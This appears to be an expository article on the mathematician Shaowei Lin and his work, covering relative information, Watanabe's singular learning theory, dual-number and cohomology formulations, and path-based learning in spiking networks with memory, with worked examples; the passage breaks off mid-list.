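# Shaowei Lin on relative information, spiking networks and agency

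## Who Shaowei Lin is and what relative information measures

Shaowei Lin is a mathematician who works on statistical learning theory, spiking neural networks (whose units exchange brief pulses, as nerve cells do) and program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from a statement of what they should do. Much of his theoretical work is based on relative information, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the true ones. Most statisticians know it as the Kullback-Leibler divergence or relative entropy, and machine learning researchers use it every day. Lin's own contribution is the hypothesis that this quantity, with a few algebraic rules, can serve as the basis for Bayesian learning theory, for learning in networks with memory and, since 2025, for the choice of actions.

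### Career

Lin earned his doctorate in mathematics at Berkeley with Bernd Sturmfels, an algebraist who also uses algebra to study statistical models. He then did postdoctoral work at Berkeley and Stanford. He has also been director of research at the Topos Institute, a Californian non-profit for research in applied category theory, the abstract mathematics of how structures compose. The institute's biography from that time, *Shaowei Lin*, also lists A*STAR (a Singapore government research agency), a faculty post at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, and two startups, Cues.sg and Awecom.

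Lin now appears to work for the Beneficial AI Foundation, an organisation around the physicist Max Tegmark, though his affiliations have overlapped. In January 2025 he still spoke for Topos. By September, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) listed him as a co-author from the foundation. A month later, *Action-Driven Processes for Continuous-Time Control* (He and Lin, 2025), which introduced his model of actions, gave a Singapore company, Ukusan Pte Ltd, as the affiliation for both authors. He probably had not left the foundation, since the programme of a January 2026 workshop lists him there and he presented the "Next Steps" part of the foundation's own slides in 2026. The evidence for his exact title is weak. It comes from the referee list in an April 2026 curriculum vitae, where a former doctoral student of his, Lim (2026), named him as the foundation's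 chief scientist.

Those next steps concern Signal Shot, which Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops the proof checker Lean, describes as a public effort to verify the Signal messaging protocol and its code. The foundation's general idea, according to the Beneficial AI Foundation job notice, is to deploy AI-written code with a proof of correctness instead of neural networks that nobody can vouch for. So his current job continues his interest in program synthesis, and he works on relative information alongside it.

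### How Lin dates the ideas, and the plan of 2020

Lin (2023) opened *All You Need Is Relative Information*, a talk to a summit on singular learning theory and AI alignment, with a slide headed "Journey". It starts in 2008 with a "dream" to "Never separate Memory from Compute", as conventional computers do and brains apparently do not. The 2009 entry is singular learning theory, Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models in which many parameter values give the same distribution. Lin's collaborators on it were Sturmfels, Mathias Drton and Watanabe. Lin dates the slogan in the talk's title to 2011, and in 2012 he began working on spiking networks with the mathematician Chris Hillar. The 2016 entry pairs the Go program AlphaGo with the motto "Inference without alignment is broke or brute." The 2017 entries are program synthesis and dependent type theory, a logic in which a program's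 type can state what the program must do. The last entry, for 2021, is category theory and "information cohomology", again with Hillar.

This retrospective is a list of slogans, and its dates are when Lin thinks he had the ideas, which may not be when he worked them out. How he worked them out is easier to follow on his website, *Types from Spikes*. He posted an outline there on 28 August 2020, titled *Motivic information, path integrals and spiking networks* (Lin, 2020), for a series under those three headings. The outline links to twelve posts, which he wrote between September 2020 and June 2021.

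The motivic strand extends relative information to measures whose values lie in a general ring (a number system with addition and multiplication) instead of the real numbers. The strand on path integrals provides tools for handling continuous-time processes by summing over all their possible histories, and for learning from gradient estimates with systematic errors. Lin's ultimate goal is to derive a learning rule for spiking networks from relative information, and six of the twelve posts belong to this strand.

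### The definition

Let $q$ and $p$ be two probability distributions over the same outcomes, where $q$ is the truth and $p$ a model of it. The relative information is

$$I_{q\|p}(X) = \sum_x q(x)\,\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Relative information $I_{q\|p}$ is the average of $\log(q/p)$ over all outcomes, weighted by $q$, where $q$ is an outcome's true probability and $p$ is the probability the model gives it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An outcome's term is negative when the model gives it too high a probability, but the average is never negative. Lin (2020), in *Building foundations of information theory on relative information*, derives this from the inequality $x - 1 - \log x \ge 0$. Substituting $x = p/q$ for each outcome, multiplying by $q$ and summing gives $I_{q\|p} \ge 0$, because the two sets of probabilities each sum to one and cancel. Equality holds only when the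 two distributions agree.

A coin makes this concrete. Suppose the coin is fair, $q = (1/2, 1/2)$, and the model expects heads three times in four, $p = (3/4, 1/4)$. Then

$$I_{q\|p} = \tfrac12\log\tfrac{1/2}{3/4} + \tfrac12\log\tfrac{1/2}{1/4} = \tfrac12\log\tfrac43 \approx 0.144 \text{ nats}.$$

Each toss of the fair coin yields on average 0.144 nats of evidence against the model. Over a hundred tosses that adds up to 14.4 nats, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 million to one. Now exchange the roles, so that the coin really is biased and the model thinks it fair:

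$$I_{p\|q} = \tfrac34\log\tfrac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac14\log\tfrac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.131 \text{ nats}.$$

The two numbers differ, so relative information is not symmetric and is only loosely a "distance" from model to truth. Its value depends on which distribution is used to take the average.

The asymmetry becomes extreme when a model assigns zero probability to something that can happen. If the coin is fair and the model gives tails probability zero, the formula divides by zero, and Lin's general definition makes the relative information infinite, since a single tail would permanently refute the model. If instead the coin always lands heads and the model assigns heads and tails equal probability, the relative information is only $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats. The formula is well defined under absolute continuity, which requires that $q(x) = 0$ wherever $p(x) = 0$. This means the model must leave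 some probability for everything that can actually happen.

### The chain rule

Most systems of interest have several parts, and the chain rule makes it possible to treat the parts one at a time. For a pair of variables it reads

$$I_{q\|p}(X,Y) = I_{q\|p}(Y|X) + I_{q\|p}(X).$$

The last term compares the two distributions of $X$ alone. The conditional term asks how badly the model predicts $Y$ once $X$ is known, on average over the true values of $X$:

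$$I_{q\|p}(Y|X) = \sum_x q(x)\sum_y q(y|x)\log\frac{q(y|x)}{p(y|x)}.$$

The proof starts by writing each joint probability as a product, $q(x,y) = q(y|x)\,q(x)$ and $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x)$. The logarithm of their ratio is then a sum of two logarithms, and averaging that sum under $q$ gives the two terms.

Let $X$ be the fair coin from before and let $Y$ be an exact copy of it. The model again gives $X$ a 3/4 probability of heads, and it treats $Y$ as a separate fair toss. The error about $X$ contributes 0.144 nats. Missing the copying adds $\log 2$, or 0.693 nats, whichever way $X$ falls. The relative information of the pair, computed directly from the four joint outcomes, is 0.837 nats, which equals the sum.

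Lin's *Conditional relative information and its axiomatizations* (2020) describes a practical use of the rule, which lets a modeller build up a picture of reality "one facet at a time" and reduce the two divergences in parallel. This works cleanly if separate parameters govern the two parts of the model. If the parts share parameters, reducing one divergence can increase the other, so the modeller can only safely minimize the sum.

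### Why Lin does not start from entropy

Lin starts with relative information and derives entropy from it, an approach he credits to earlier work by Robert Gray and Philip Chodrow. Textbooks usually do the reverse, starting with entropy, $H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$, which measures the uncertainty in a single distribution. One of Lin's reasons is that several familiar methods minimize relative information. The simplest is maximum likelihood, which takes data $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ and picks the parameter $w$ that maximizes $\sum_i \log p(x_i|w)$. Since the true probabilities $q(x_i)$ do not depend on $w$, the same choice minimizes the average of $\log\big(q(x_i)/p(x_i|w)\big)$. Lin (2021) points out in *All You Need Is Relative Information* that the expected value of this average is exactly the relative information. His other reason, still a plan when he wrote it down in 2020, was that he expected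 the motivic version to yield path integrals without convergence problems.

For the reversal to work, entropy has to come out as a special case. Lin gets it by comparing two ways of producing a pair $(X_1, X_2)$. In one, $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$, so the pair $(i,i)$ has probability $p(i)$ and every unequal pair has probability zero. In the other, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent draws from $p$, and the pair $(i,j)$ has probability $p(i)p(j)$. Take the copy as the truth and the independent draws as the model. Only equal pairs contribute, and

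$$I_{\text{copy}\|\text{independent}} = \sum_i p(i)\log\frac{p(i)}{p(i)\,p(i)} = -\sum_i p(i)\log p(i) = H(X).$$

Entropy, on this reading, is the information gained by learning that two variables assumed to be unrelated are identical. It is 0.693 nats for a fair coin and 0.562 nats for the coin that lands heads three times in four. The second figure is lower because two unrelated coins with that bias already agree more often than two fair ones.

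The case for relative information is strongest with continuous variables. The usual move there is to replace the sum in the entropy formula by an integral over a density, and the result depends on the units. A length spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres has entropy $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. In centimetres the same length has $\log 200 \approx 5.30$, and in kilometres the value is negative. Relative information has no such trouble. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, and the factor cancels in the ratio $q/p$. If the truth spreads the length evenly over the first metre and the model over both, the relative information is $\log 2$ in any unit. Lin's general definition dispenses with densities altogether:

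$$I_{Q\|P} = \int \log\frac{dQ}{dP}\,dQ.$$

Here $dQ/dP$ is the Radon-Nikodym derivative, the local ratio of the two measures. It exists whenever $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$.

The copy construction does not justify the integral formula for the entropy of a continuous variable. Two independent draws coincide with probability zero, while a copy always coincides with the original, so absolute continuity fails and the relative information is infinite. This is reasonable because an exact copy of a real number fixes infinitely many digits. But Lin writes the derivation with integrals on a slide in *Relative Information and the Dual Numbers* (2025) and ends at $\int p\log(1/p)\,dx$, which depends on the units of $x$. The last step is valid only for discrete variables. Correcting it somewhat strengthens his case, because it shows that the problem in the continuous case lies with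 entropy.

Lin also describes a fix by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who measured a distribution against the uniform one. For $n$ outcomes, the relative information is then $\log n - H(X)$, which is zero for a uniform variable and grows as the variable becomes more structured (Jaynes's own quantity has the opposite sign). This measure extends to continuous variables only where a uniform distribution exists, and there is none on the whole real line.

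### Hidden variables, processes and spiking neurons

Lin's applications need three more notions. One is the hidden variable, a quantity that a model uses but the data never record, such as the illness behind a list of symptoms. The modeller gives probabilities to symptoms and illness together, but can check only the symptoms. Lin is not consistent about whether a network's memory counts as a hidden variable. In his June 2023 slides he wrote that memory states are "Not latent/hidden variables!", but in the abstract of *Online learning for spiking neural networks with relative information rate* (2023), a talk he gave that December, he equated the two. The June version is more useful because a network writes its own memory and could have written something else, whereas an illness is a fact about the patient that the modeller has to infer.

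A stochastic process is a family of random variables, one for each moment, such as the weather each day or the voltage of a cell at every instant. One outcome of a process is an entire history, so comparing a model process with a true one means comparing probabilities of histories. Such histories often have no density in the ordinary sense, which is the practical reason Lin wanted a definition that works without one.

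In the standard model of a spiking neuron that He and Lin describe, incoming current raises the neuron's electrical potential, which otherwise falls back towards a resting level. When the potential crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse, called a spike, which feeds into the neurons downstream. Neurons pass nothing to one another between spikes.

This efficiency is part of the appeal. Lin compared the roughly 20 watts used by a human brain with the estimated 55 gigawatt-hours used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, and converted the latter into more than six million human years. That conversion is wrong, because a 20-watt brain would take about 314,000 years to use that much energy. Six million years would be right for a one-watt brain.

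He and Lin also describe a variant of the neuron in which the potential sets only the probability of a spike at each moment. This makes the network's own activity a stochastic process, and relative information can compare its histories with those of a model.

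## The algebra of relative information and its link to Bayesian learning

A statistician who fits a model to data compares the truth $q$ with a whole family of distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each value of the parameters $w$. Relative information then becomes a function of the parameters,

$$K(w) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)},$$

and it is zero exactly where the model reproduces the truth. The statistician does not know $q$ and has only observations $X_1,\ldots,X_n$, which give a sample version,

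$$K_n(w) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log\frac{q(X_i)}{p(X_i|w)},$$

whose expected value is $K(w)$. Maximum likelihood picks the $w$ that minimizes $K_n$.

A Bayesian starts from a prior density $\varphi(w)$ and reweights it by how well each $w$ predicts the data. In his September 2021 slides, Lin writes the resulting posterior as $\varphi(w)e^{-nK_n(w)}/Z_n$, where $Z_n = \int \varphi(w)e^{-nK_n(w)}dw$. The free energy $F_n = -\log Z_n$ is low when the model family, averaged over its prior, assigns the data a high probability, so Bayesians use it to choose between families.

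### From the zeta function to the free energy

In a regular model a single parameter value gives the truth, and $K$ looks like a bowl around it. The free energy then grows like $\frac d2\log n$ for $d$ parameters, which is the basis of the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Neural networks are not regular, because swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged, and so does changing a neuron's incoming weights when its outgoing weight is zero. So $K$ is zero on whole curves and surfaces, which may cross. Watanabe's singular learning theory covers these models too.

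It is easiest to begin with $K$ in place of the random $K_n$, which gives $Z(n) = \int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)dw$. When $n$ is large, only parameters with $K(w)$ of order $1/n$ or less contribute much, so the question is how much prior mass lies there. Let $V(t)$ be the prior mass of the region where $K(w)<t$, and let $v(t)=V'(t)$, the density of states. Sorting the parameters by their value of $K$ turns two integrals over $w$ into integrals over $t$:

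$$Z(n)=\int_0^\infty e^{-nt}\,v(t)\,dt, \qquad \zeta(z)=\int K(w)^z\varphi(w)\,dw=\int_0^\infty t^z\,v(t)\,dt.$$

$Z(n)$ is the Laplace transform of $v$, and the zeta function of the model, $\zeta(z)$, is the Mellin transform of $v$, which uses powers of $t$ instead of exponentials. Both transforms have inverses. According to *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020), Watanabe takes the Mellin transform, discards the smaller terms and transforms back.

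The zeta function is finite when $z$ has a positive real part. It extends to the rest of the complex plane except for poles, points where it becomes infinite, and these are all negative rational numbers. Let $-\lambda$ be the largest pole and $m$ its order. This pole makes $v(t)$ behave like $t^{\lambda-1}(\log\frac1t)^{m-1}$ near zero, up to a constant factor, and $Z(n)$ like $n^{-\lambda}(\log n)^{m-1}$. Taking minus the logarithm gives

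$$F_n = \lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O_p(1),$$

where $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that does not grow with $n$. The differences between $K_n$ and $K$ enter only there. The number $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold, and $m$ is its multiplicity. (Lin's 2021 slides have $K^{-z}$ in the integral, so his poles are positive and $\lambda$ is the smallest.)

In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), the theorem assumes that the log density ratio $\log(q/p)$ is analytic in the parameters and that the prior and the parameter space satisfy mild conditions. In *Singular Asymptotics of SPADE in Quantum Source Discrimination* (2026), the formula also assumes that some parameter value gives the true distribution exactly. The theorem describes only the limit of large $n$, which *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026)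 treats as a weakness, and that paper develops a version for finite samples.

### Two worked cases

Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the model has the right variance but an unknown mean $w$, with a uniform prior on $[0,1]$. Then $K(w)=w^2$, the prior mass where $K<t$ is $\sqrt t$, and

$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1 w^{2z}\,dw=\frac{1}{2z+1}.$$

The only pole is at $z=-1/2$, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$.

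Now let the mean be a product $w_1w_2$ of two parameters, each uniform on $[0,1]$, as in the smallest possible two-layer linear network. Then $K=w_1^2w_2^2$, which is zero along two edges of the unit square that meet at the origin. The integral factors:

$$\zeta(z)=\int_0^1 w_1^{2z}\,dw_1\int_0^1 w_2^{2z}\,dw_2=\frac{1}{(2z+1)^2}.$$

The pole stays at $-1/2$ but now has order 2, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. Watanabe's *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) gives the rule $\lambda=d/2$ for regular models, so a regular model with two parameters has $\lambda=1$. The table compares the cases, using $K$ in place of $K_n$ for the free energy.

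| $K$ | $\lambda$ | $m$ | Prior mass where $K<0.0001$ | Free energy at $n=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1/2 | 1 | 1% | 4.7 nats |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1/2 | 2 | 5.6% | 3.0 nats |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 9.5 nats |

The product model has a lower free energy than the one-parameter model, despite having two parameters, because more of its prior lies close to the truth. This depends on the true mean being 0. If the mean were 0.3, $K$ would be zero along a smooth curve, and $m$ would drop to 1.

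Few models have a $K$ that factors so simply. Watanabe's general proof uses resolution of singularities, a change of coordinates from algebraic geometry that turns $K$ locally into a product of even powers $\mu_1^{2k_1}\cdots\mu_d^{2k_d}$. The change also multiplies volumes by a factor $\mu_1^{h_1}\cdots\mu_d^{h_d}$. Each coordinate with $k_i>0$ then gives a pole at $-(h_i+1)/(2k_i)$. For $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the substitution $w_1=\mu_1$, $w_2=\mu_1\mu_2$ gives $\mu_1^2(1+\mu_2^2)$ with volume factor $\mu_1$. The factor $1+\mu_2^2$ is never zero, so it does not move the pole. Therefore $k_1=1$, $h_1=1$ and $\lambda=1$, as expected.

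The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also determines how well a Bayesian predicts. The expected relative information from the Bayesian prediction to the truth equals the expected rise in free energy from one more observation, roughly $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n\approx\lambda/n$. Lin's 2021 slides correctly give the error as $o(1/n)$, which is smaller than the main term, but the October 2023 version gives $O(1/n)$, which would allow an error as large as $\lambda/n$ itself.

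### What the level sets determine

Lin summarized the theory on a slide for a June 2023 talk: "Level sets of relative information H(s) unlock everything else." A level set consists of all parameters at which $K$ takes a given value, and the density of states measures its size, weighted by the prior. In the talk's abstract, Lin adds that the Fourier, Laplace and Mellin transforms of this density describe different aspects of learning. The Laplace and Mellin transforms are $Z(n)$ and $\zeta(z)$ from above. *Asymptotic Accuracy of Bayes Estimation for Latent Variables with Redundancy* (2012) makes a similar point, that the asymptotic form of any one of these functions gives the others.

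Level sets also give more information than curvature does. In slides from 2021, Lin calls flatness and curvature "not good enough" for choosing models. For example, $K=w^4$ and $K=w^6$ both have zero curvature at the origin, but their learning coefficients are 1/4 and 1/6.

"Everything else" is still too strong, since the level sets of $K$ do not describe how $K_n$ fluctuates around it. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* gives the average Bayesian training error as about $(\lambda-2\nu)/n$, where $\nu$ is a separate constant called the singular fluctuation. Watanabe defines $\nu$ through the posterior variance of the log-likelihood ratio, and the zeta function does not give its value. The error of maximum likelihood depends on the maximum of a random process over the set $K=0$. Lin conjectured in 2021 that this error is much larger than the Bayesian one in singular models.

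### Measures with values in a ring

Zeta functions are better known from number theory, and Lin wanted a definition of relative information that would apply there too. *Motivic relative information*, his October 2020 sketch of one, begins with measures whose values may lie in a ring other than the real numbers. For example, a topologist may assign a shape its Euler characteristic, and a physicist may assign a quantum event a path integral. Like ordinary volumes, these values add over disjoint pieces and multiply over products.

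The general construction gives each object $X$ a symbol $[X]$. Equivalent objects share a symbol, the disjoint union of $X$ and $Y$ has symbol $[X]+[Y]$, and their product has symbol $[X][Y]$. The symbols generate the Grothendieck ring, and a motivic measure is a map from it to a ring $R$ that preserves sums and products. For finite sets, the Grothendieck ring is the integers and the measure is counting. For algebraic varieties, which are solution sets of polynomial equations, the ring is much harder to understand, and two non-zero elements can have product zero.

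Relative information needs a quotient and a logarithm, and a general ring may have neither. Lin therefore considers distributions of the form used in statistical physics,

$$Q_s(i)=\frac{a_i\,e^{-sE_i}}{\zeta(s)},\qquad \zeta(s)=\sum_i a_i\,e^{-sE_i},$$

where $E_i$ is the energy of state $i$ and $s$ the inverse temperature. He takes $Q_s$ as the truth and $Q_0$, the distribution at infinite temperature, as the model. The coefficients $a_i$ cancel in the ratio $Q_s/Q_0$, which leaves

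$$I_{Q_s\|Q_0}=\log\zeta(0)-\log\zeta(s)+s\,\frac{\zeta'(s)}{\zeta(s)}.$$

This formula contains only $\zeta$, its logarithm and its derivative, so the $a_i$ can be elements of a ring. Lin applies it to the Hasse-Weil zeta function, which encodes how many solutions a system of polynomial equations has over a finite field and its extensions. He then applies it to Kapranov's generalization, where values of a motivic measure replace the counts and the relative information becomes a power series. Much of this restates *Motivic Information* (2020), where Marcolli proved that her motivic entropy has analogues of the properties that characterize information loss on finite sets.

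The problem already arises for a variety with a single point, whose zeta function is $1+u+u^2+\cdots=1/(1-u)$ with $u=e^{-s}$. At $u=1/2$ this gives a geometric distribution with an entropy of 1.386 nats. But $Q_0$ has $u=1$, and would have to give every non-negative integer the same probability, which is impossible. Lin excludes this case by assuming that $\zeta$ is holomorphic at $s=0$. Every smooth projective variety also has a pole at $s=0$, so the assumption excludes many of the examples that algebraic geometers care about most.

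There is also no direct link to learning yet. The learning zeta function is an integral over parameters, while these zeta functions are sums over geometric objects. In *Posted in 2020*, Lin (2020) describes a post from two days earlier as outlining the "similarities" between the two kinds, but a similarity does not give a way to compute $\lambda$. A general ring also has no order, so we cannot look for the model with the smallest motivic relative information.

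### Dual numbers

Lin's later work with Hillar contains a theorem and uses a much smaller number system, the dual numbers. A dual number has the form $a+b\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is nonzero but $\varepsilon^2=0$. Lin and Hillar store the total measure in $a$ and the relative information in $b$. The total measure need not be one, but the truth and the model must have the same total $T$. The relative information is then $T$ times its value for the normalized distributions.

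Take one comparison with mass 2 and information 0.5, and an independent one with mass 3 and information 0.2. Placing them side by side as a disjoint union adds the dual numbers and gives $5+0.7\varepsilon$. Forming the product of the two gives

$$(2+0.5\varepsilon)(3+0.2\varepsilon)=6+(2\cdot0.2+3\cdot0.5)\varepsilon=6+1.9\varepsilon,$$

since the $\varepsilon^2$ term vanishes. Normalizing confirms the result. Per unit of mass the two informations are 0.25 and 0.067, they add up to 0.317 because the comparisons are independent, and six times that is 1.9. The product rule has the same form as the rule for differentiating a product, $d(fg)=g\,df+f\,dg$.

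The chain rule needs a third operation, $(a+b\varepsilon)\circ(a+c\varepsilon)=a+(b+c)\varepsilon$, which keeps the mass fixed and adds only the information. For the copied coin from earlier, it combines $1+0.693\varepsilon$ and $1+0.144\varepsilon$ into $1+0.837\varepsilon$.

In January 2025, Lin presented the theorem that joins these rules. He takes a collection of spaces, with maps that forget detail (from a pair of coins to the first coin, for instance), closed under disjoint unions and products. To each map he assigns the dual number made of its total measure and its conditional relative information. He proves that this assignment is a rig functor, meaning that it preserves composition, sums and products, by checking the three rules in turn. (A rig is a ring without subtraction.) Lin had stated the theorem for finite sets in his October 2023 slides, and the 2025 version extends it to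 general measurable spaces.

### Which rules single out relative information

The idea of treating relative information as a functor is older. Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, work with finite sets that carry probability distributions. A map in their setting consists of a measurement, which reports something about a system's state, and a hypothesis, which guesses the state from the report. With the copied coin, the measurement reports the first coin and the hypothesis treats the second as a separate fair toss. Their theorem concerns rules that assign each such map a number between zero and infinity and add these numbers under composition. Such a rule must be a constant multiple of relative information if it satisfies three conditions:

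- It is zero whenever the hypothesis is exactly right.
- It respects random choices between measurements, so that tossing a coin to choose one gives the average of their values.
- It is lower semicontinuous, so it may jump down in a limit but never up.

The last condition is weaker than continuity because relative information is not continuous. Suppose a coin's true probability of tails is $1/k$ and the model's is $e^{-k}$. As $k$ grows, both distributions approach that of a coin that always lands heads. The relative information between them approaches 1, even though it is zero in the limiting case where both are equal.

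Lin's 2020 list of axioms, in *Conditional relative information and its axiomatizations*, does require continuity, so relative information itself fails that axiom in cases like this one. The other axioms are the chain rule, scaling, and the rules for sums and products. Together, the axioms do not single out relative information, because on finite sets the conditional entropy of the truth satisfies all of them, though it does not depend on the model at all. The dual-number theorem has the same problem, since putting that entropy in the $\varepsilon$ part also gives a rig functor. The Baez-Fritz condition that a correct hypothesis has zero information rules entropy out, and Lin included it in June 2023 under the name "localization".

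So Lin and Hillar contribute a different setting more than a stronger characterization. They allow arbitrary finite mass and infinite spaces, and combine mass and information in one algebraic object. *Singular learning, relative information and the dual numbers* (Lin, 2024) says that their functors determine relative information "up to a scalar multiple". But the 2025 slides prove only that relative information gives such a functor. For uniqueness, the slides cite earlier papers, including Baez and Fritz, whose proof covers finite sets.

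In 2020, Lin was unsure whether the product rule follows from the other axioms on infinite spaces. A footnote in the 2025 slides confirms that the chain and sum rules imply it. On finite sets, we can see why by cutting the product into slices, one for each outcome of the second factor. Each slice is a scaled copy of the comparison on the first factor, so the sum rule gives the first factor's information times the second factor's mass. Exchanging the factors gives the other term, and the chain rule adds the two.

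### The cohomology conjecture

The resemblance to differentiation led Lin to a conjecture in June 2023: relative information is a cocycle in the Hochschild cohomology of a certain algebra. Hochschild cohomology studies an algebra $A$, a system whose elements one can add, multiply and scale, by means of maps defined on it. In degree one, take a linear map $\delta$ from $A$ to itself and compute

$$a\,\delta(b)-\delta(ab)+\delta(a)\,b.$$

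If this expression is zero for all $a$ and $b$, then $\delta$ is a cocycle and obeys the product rule of calculus. Differentiation of polynomials is an example. For $a=x^2$ and $b=x^3$, the expression is $3x^4-5x^4+2x^4=0$.

Lin builds his algebra from functors that send a single map between spaces to the dual numbers and satisfy the localization condition. On the overview slide for this part of the talk, he claims that relative information generates the derivations, another name for these cocycles. Eight slides later, he states only a weaker conjecture, that relative information is one of them. A proof would place the product rule in a theory that also has higher degrees, where there might be more quantities of the same kind. Lin asks what those would be, and whether densities of states and zeta functions exist in this setting.

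Lin had reason to expect this, because Pierre Baudot and Daniel Bennequin had already found a similar result for entropy. As Math3ma's *Entropy + Algebra + Topology = ?* explains, in 2015 they constructed a cohomology theory in which entropy represents the unique cocycle of degree one. Vigneaux extended their definition to a broader class of observables in *Information structures and their cohomology*. Neither result proves Lin's conjecture, which concerns relative information and a different algebra.

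Lin's later talks neither prove the conjecture nor restate it. In October 2023 he mentioned cohomology in one line near the end and added background slides on Vigneaux's work. In his October 2024 abstract, he wrote that he might discuss the connection "if time permits". His January 2025 slides again have a single line on cohomology, and they add a reference to a talk on Hochschild cohomology and Shannon entropy. None of the later titles on his archive page *Posted in 2025* (2025) concerns the subject.

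The algebra has not yet yielded a new result about learning. Watanabe proved the free energy formula and the $\lambda/n$ error with resolution of singularities, without dual numbers or cohomology. In *Information topos theory*, Lin's (2022) hopes for the generalized theory extended beyond learning to a substitute for space-time that would help explain quantum mechanics and gravity. The rule he uses for learning algorithms is the chain rule, which he applies to the histories of a network with memory.

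## How a spiking network with memory could learn

A history of a spiking network is a record, in continuous time, of which neurons fired and when. To compare the network's histories with a model's, Lin first needs the probability of a whole history.

### The probability of a path

Lin models the network as a continuous-time Markov chain, which jumps from its present state $c$ to another state $c'$ at a rate $\Gamma_{cc'}$ that depends on nothing earlier. At a rate of 10 per second, the chance of a jump in the next millisecond is about 1%. He calculates path probabilities with a standard method called uniformization. Imagine a clock that ticks at random, $R$ times a second on average, where $R$ is larger than the total rate of leaving any state. At each tick the network jumps to $c'$ with probability $P_{cc'}=\Gamma_{cc'}/R$, and otherwise it stays where it is. A history of length $T$ with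 $n$ ticks and successive states $c_0,\ldots,c_n$ then has probability

$$\pi(c_0)\;e^{-RT}\frac{(RT)^n}{n!}\;\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}P_{c_ic_{i+1}}.$$

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, the second is the Poisson probability of $n$ ticks, and the product covers the jumps. (Lin writes the probability of staying as $1-\Gamma_{cc}/R$. Since he defines $\Gamma_{cc}$ as minus the total rate of leaving, the sign should be a plus, and his final formulas are consistent with that.)

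The probability of an event is a sum over all the histories that contain it. Take a neuron that fires 10 times a second on average, and ask how likely it is to stay silent for a tenth of a second. Each tick leaves it silent with probability $1-10/R$, so the answer is

$$\sum_{n=0}^\infty e^{-R/10}\frac{(R/10)^n}{n!}\Big(1-\frac{10}{R}\Big)^n=e^{-1}\approx 0.37.$$

The clock rate cancels, as it should, because the clock is only a device for counting.

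This sum is a simple case of what Lin calls a path integral, the average of some quantity over all possible histories. In *Path integrals and continuous-time Markov chains* (2020), he begins with quantities that depend on the path at finitely many moments. Their averages are ordinary integrals, and he reaches other quantities by taking limits. Physicists write $\int e^{-S(x)}\,Dx$, as if one could weight each path $x$ according to its "action" $S(x)$ and add up the results evenly over all paths. Lin treats this as shorthand because the even measure $Dx$ does not exist in the usual sense. The shorthand suggests an analogy with Bayesian learning, though the learning algorithm does not use it. Sorting paths by their action would turn the path integral into a Laplace transform, just as sorting parameters by $K$ did for $Z(n)$.

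### Information per second

The relative information between two processes usually keeps growing as the history gets longer, so Lin minimizes its long-run growth per unit of time, the relative information rate. Suppose a neuron really fires 10 times a second and the model expects 5. In a very short interval $\delta$, a spike has true probability $10\delta$ and contributes $\log 2$, because the model thought it half as likely. Silence is nearly certain and contributes about $-5\delta$, because the model thought it slightly more likely than it was. Per second, this gives

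$$10\log 2-10+5\approx 1.93\text{ nats}.$$

Ten seconds of spikes yield an average of 19.3 nats of evidence against the model, a likelihood ratio of about 240 million to one. With the roles exchanged, the rate is 1.53 nats a second.

For a whole network, the rate is the sum of such terms over the neurons $j$, averaged over the share of time $\bar\pi(c)$ that the network spends in each state:

$$\sum_c\bar\pi(c)\sum_j\Big(\rho^q_j\log\frac{\rho^q_j}{\rho^p_j}-\rho^q_j+\rho^p_j\Big).$$

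Here $\rho^q_j$ and $\rho^p_j$ are the true and modelled firing rates in state $c$. Lin derives an equivalent formula from uniformization by letting the clock run infinitely fast. With a slower clock, the ticks without a spike would count as extra evidence. For the neuron above, $R=20$ would give 2.88 nats a second and $R=1000$ would give 1.94.

In discrete time, the chain rule splits the relative information of a history into one term per step. In the March 2021 post *Process learning with relative information*, Lin uses Kingman's subadditive ergodic theorem to show that the average term approaches the relative information of a single step far in the future. The starting state has no effect on this limit, so the objective depends only on how the process changes from one step to the next.

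This requires strong stationarity, meaning that the statistics of the process stay the same over time. Lin assumes it for the rest of the series. Without it, an update that improves the prediction of the present step may increase the earlier terms by more than it reduces the present one.

### Memory that the network writes itself

Suppose each toss of a coin repeats the toss two steps earlier. The latest toss doesn't help predict the next one, so a model without memory loses $\log 2$ nats at every step. Storing the toss before the latest takes one bit of memory and reduces the loss to zero.

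In *Relative inference with mutable processes* (2021), Lin calls such a memory "mutable". The system knows the probabilities with which it sets the memory and can change them, but it does not know and cannot change the probabilities of a hidden fact about the world. The memory doesn't have to represent anything in the environment, because Lin requires only that the model's predictions match the observations.

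Let $X$ be the history of the environment and $Z$ the history of the memory. A memory model $q_\mu$ produces each new memory state, and a generative model $p_\theta$ predicts environment and memory together. (Lin calls the memory model the discriminator and writes it as $q_\lambda$.) By the chain rule, $I_{q\|p}(X,Z)$ is the sum of the prediction error $I_{q\|p}(X)$ and a conditional term $I_{q\|p}(Z|X)$. Reducing the sum therefore reduces an upper bound on the prediction error.

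How low the bound can go depends on what the memory model may use. Lin distinguishes three main settings:

- **No constraint.** Each memory state may depend on the whole history of the environment, including its future. The conditional term can then vanish, and the optimum is as good as for $X$ alone.
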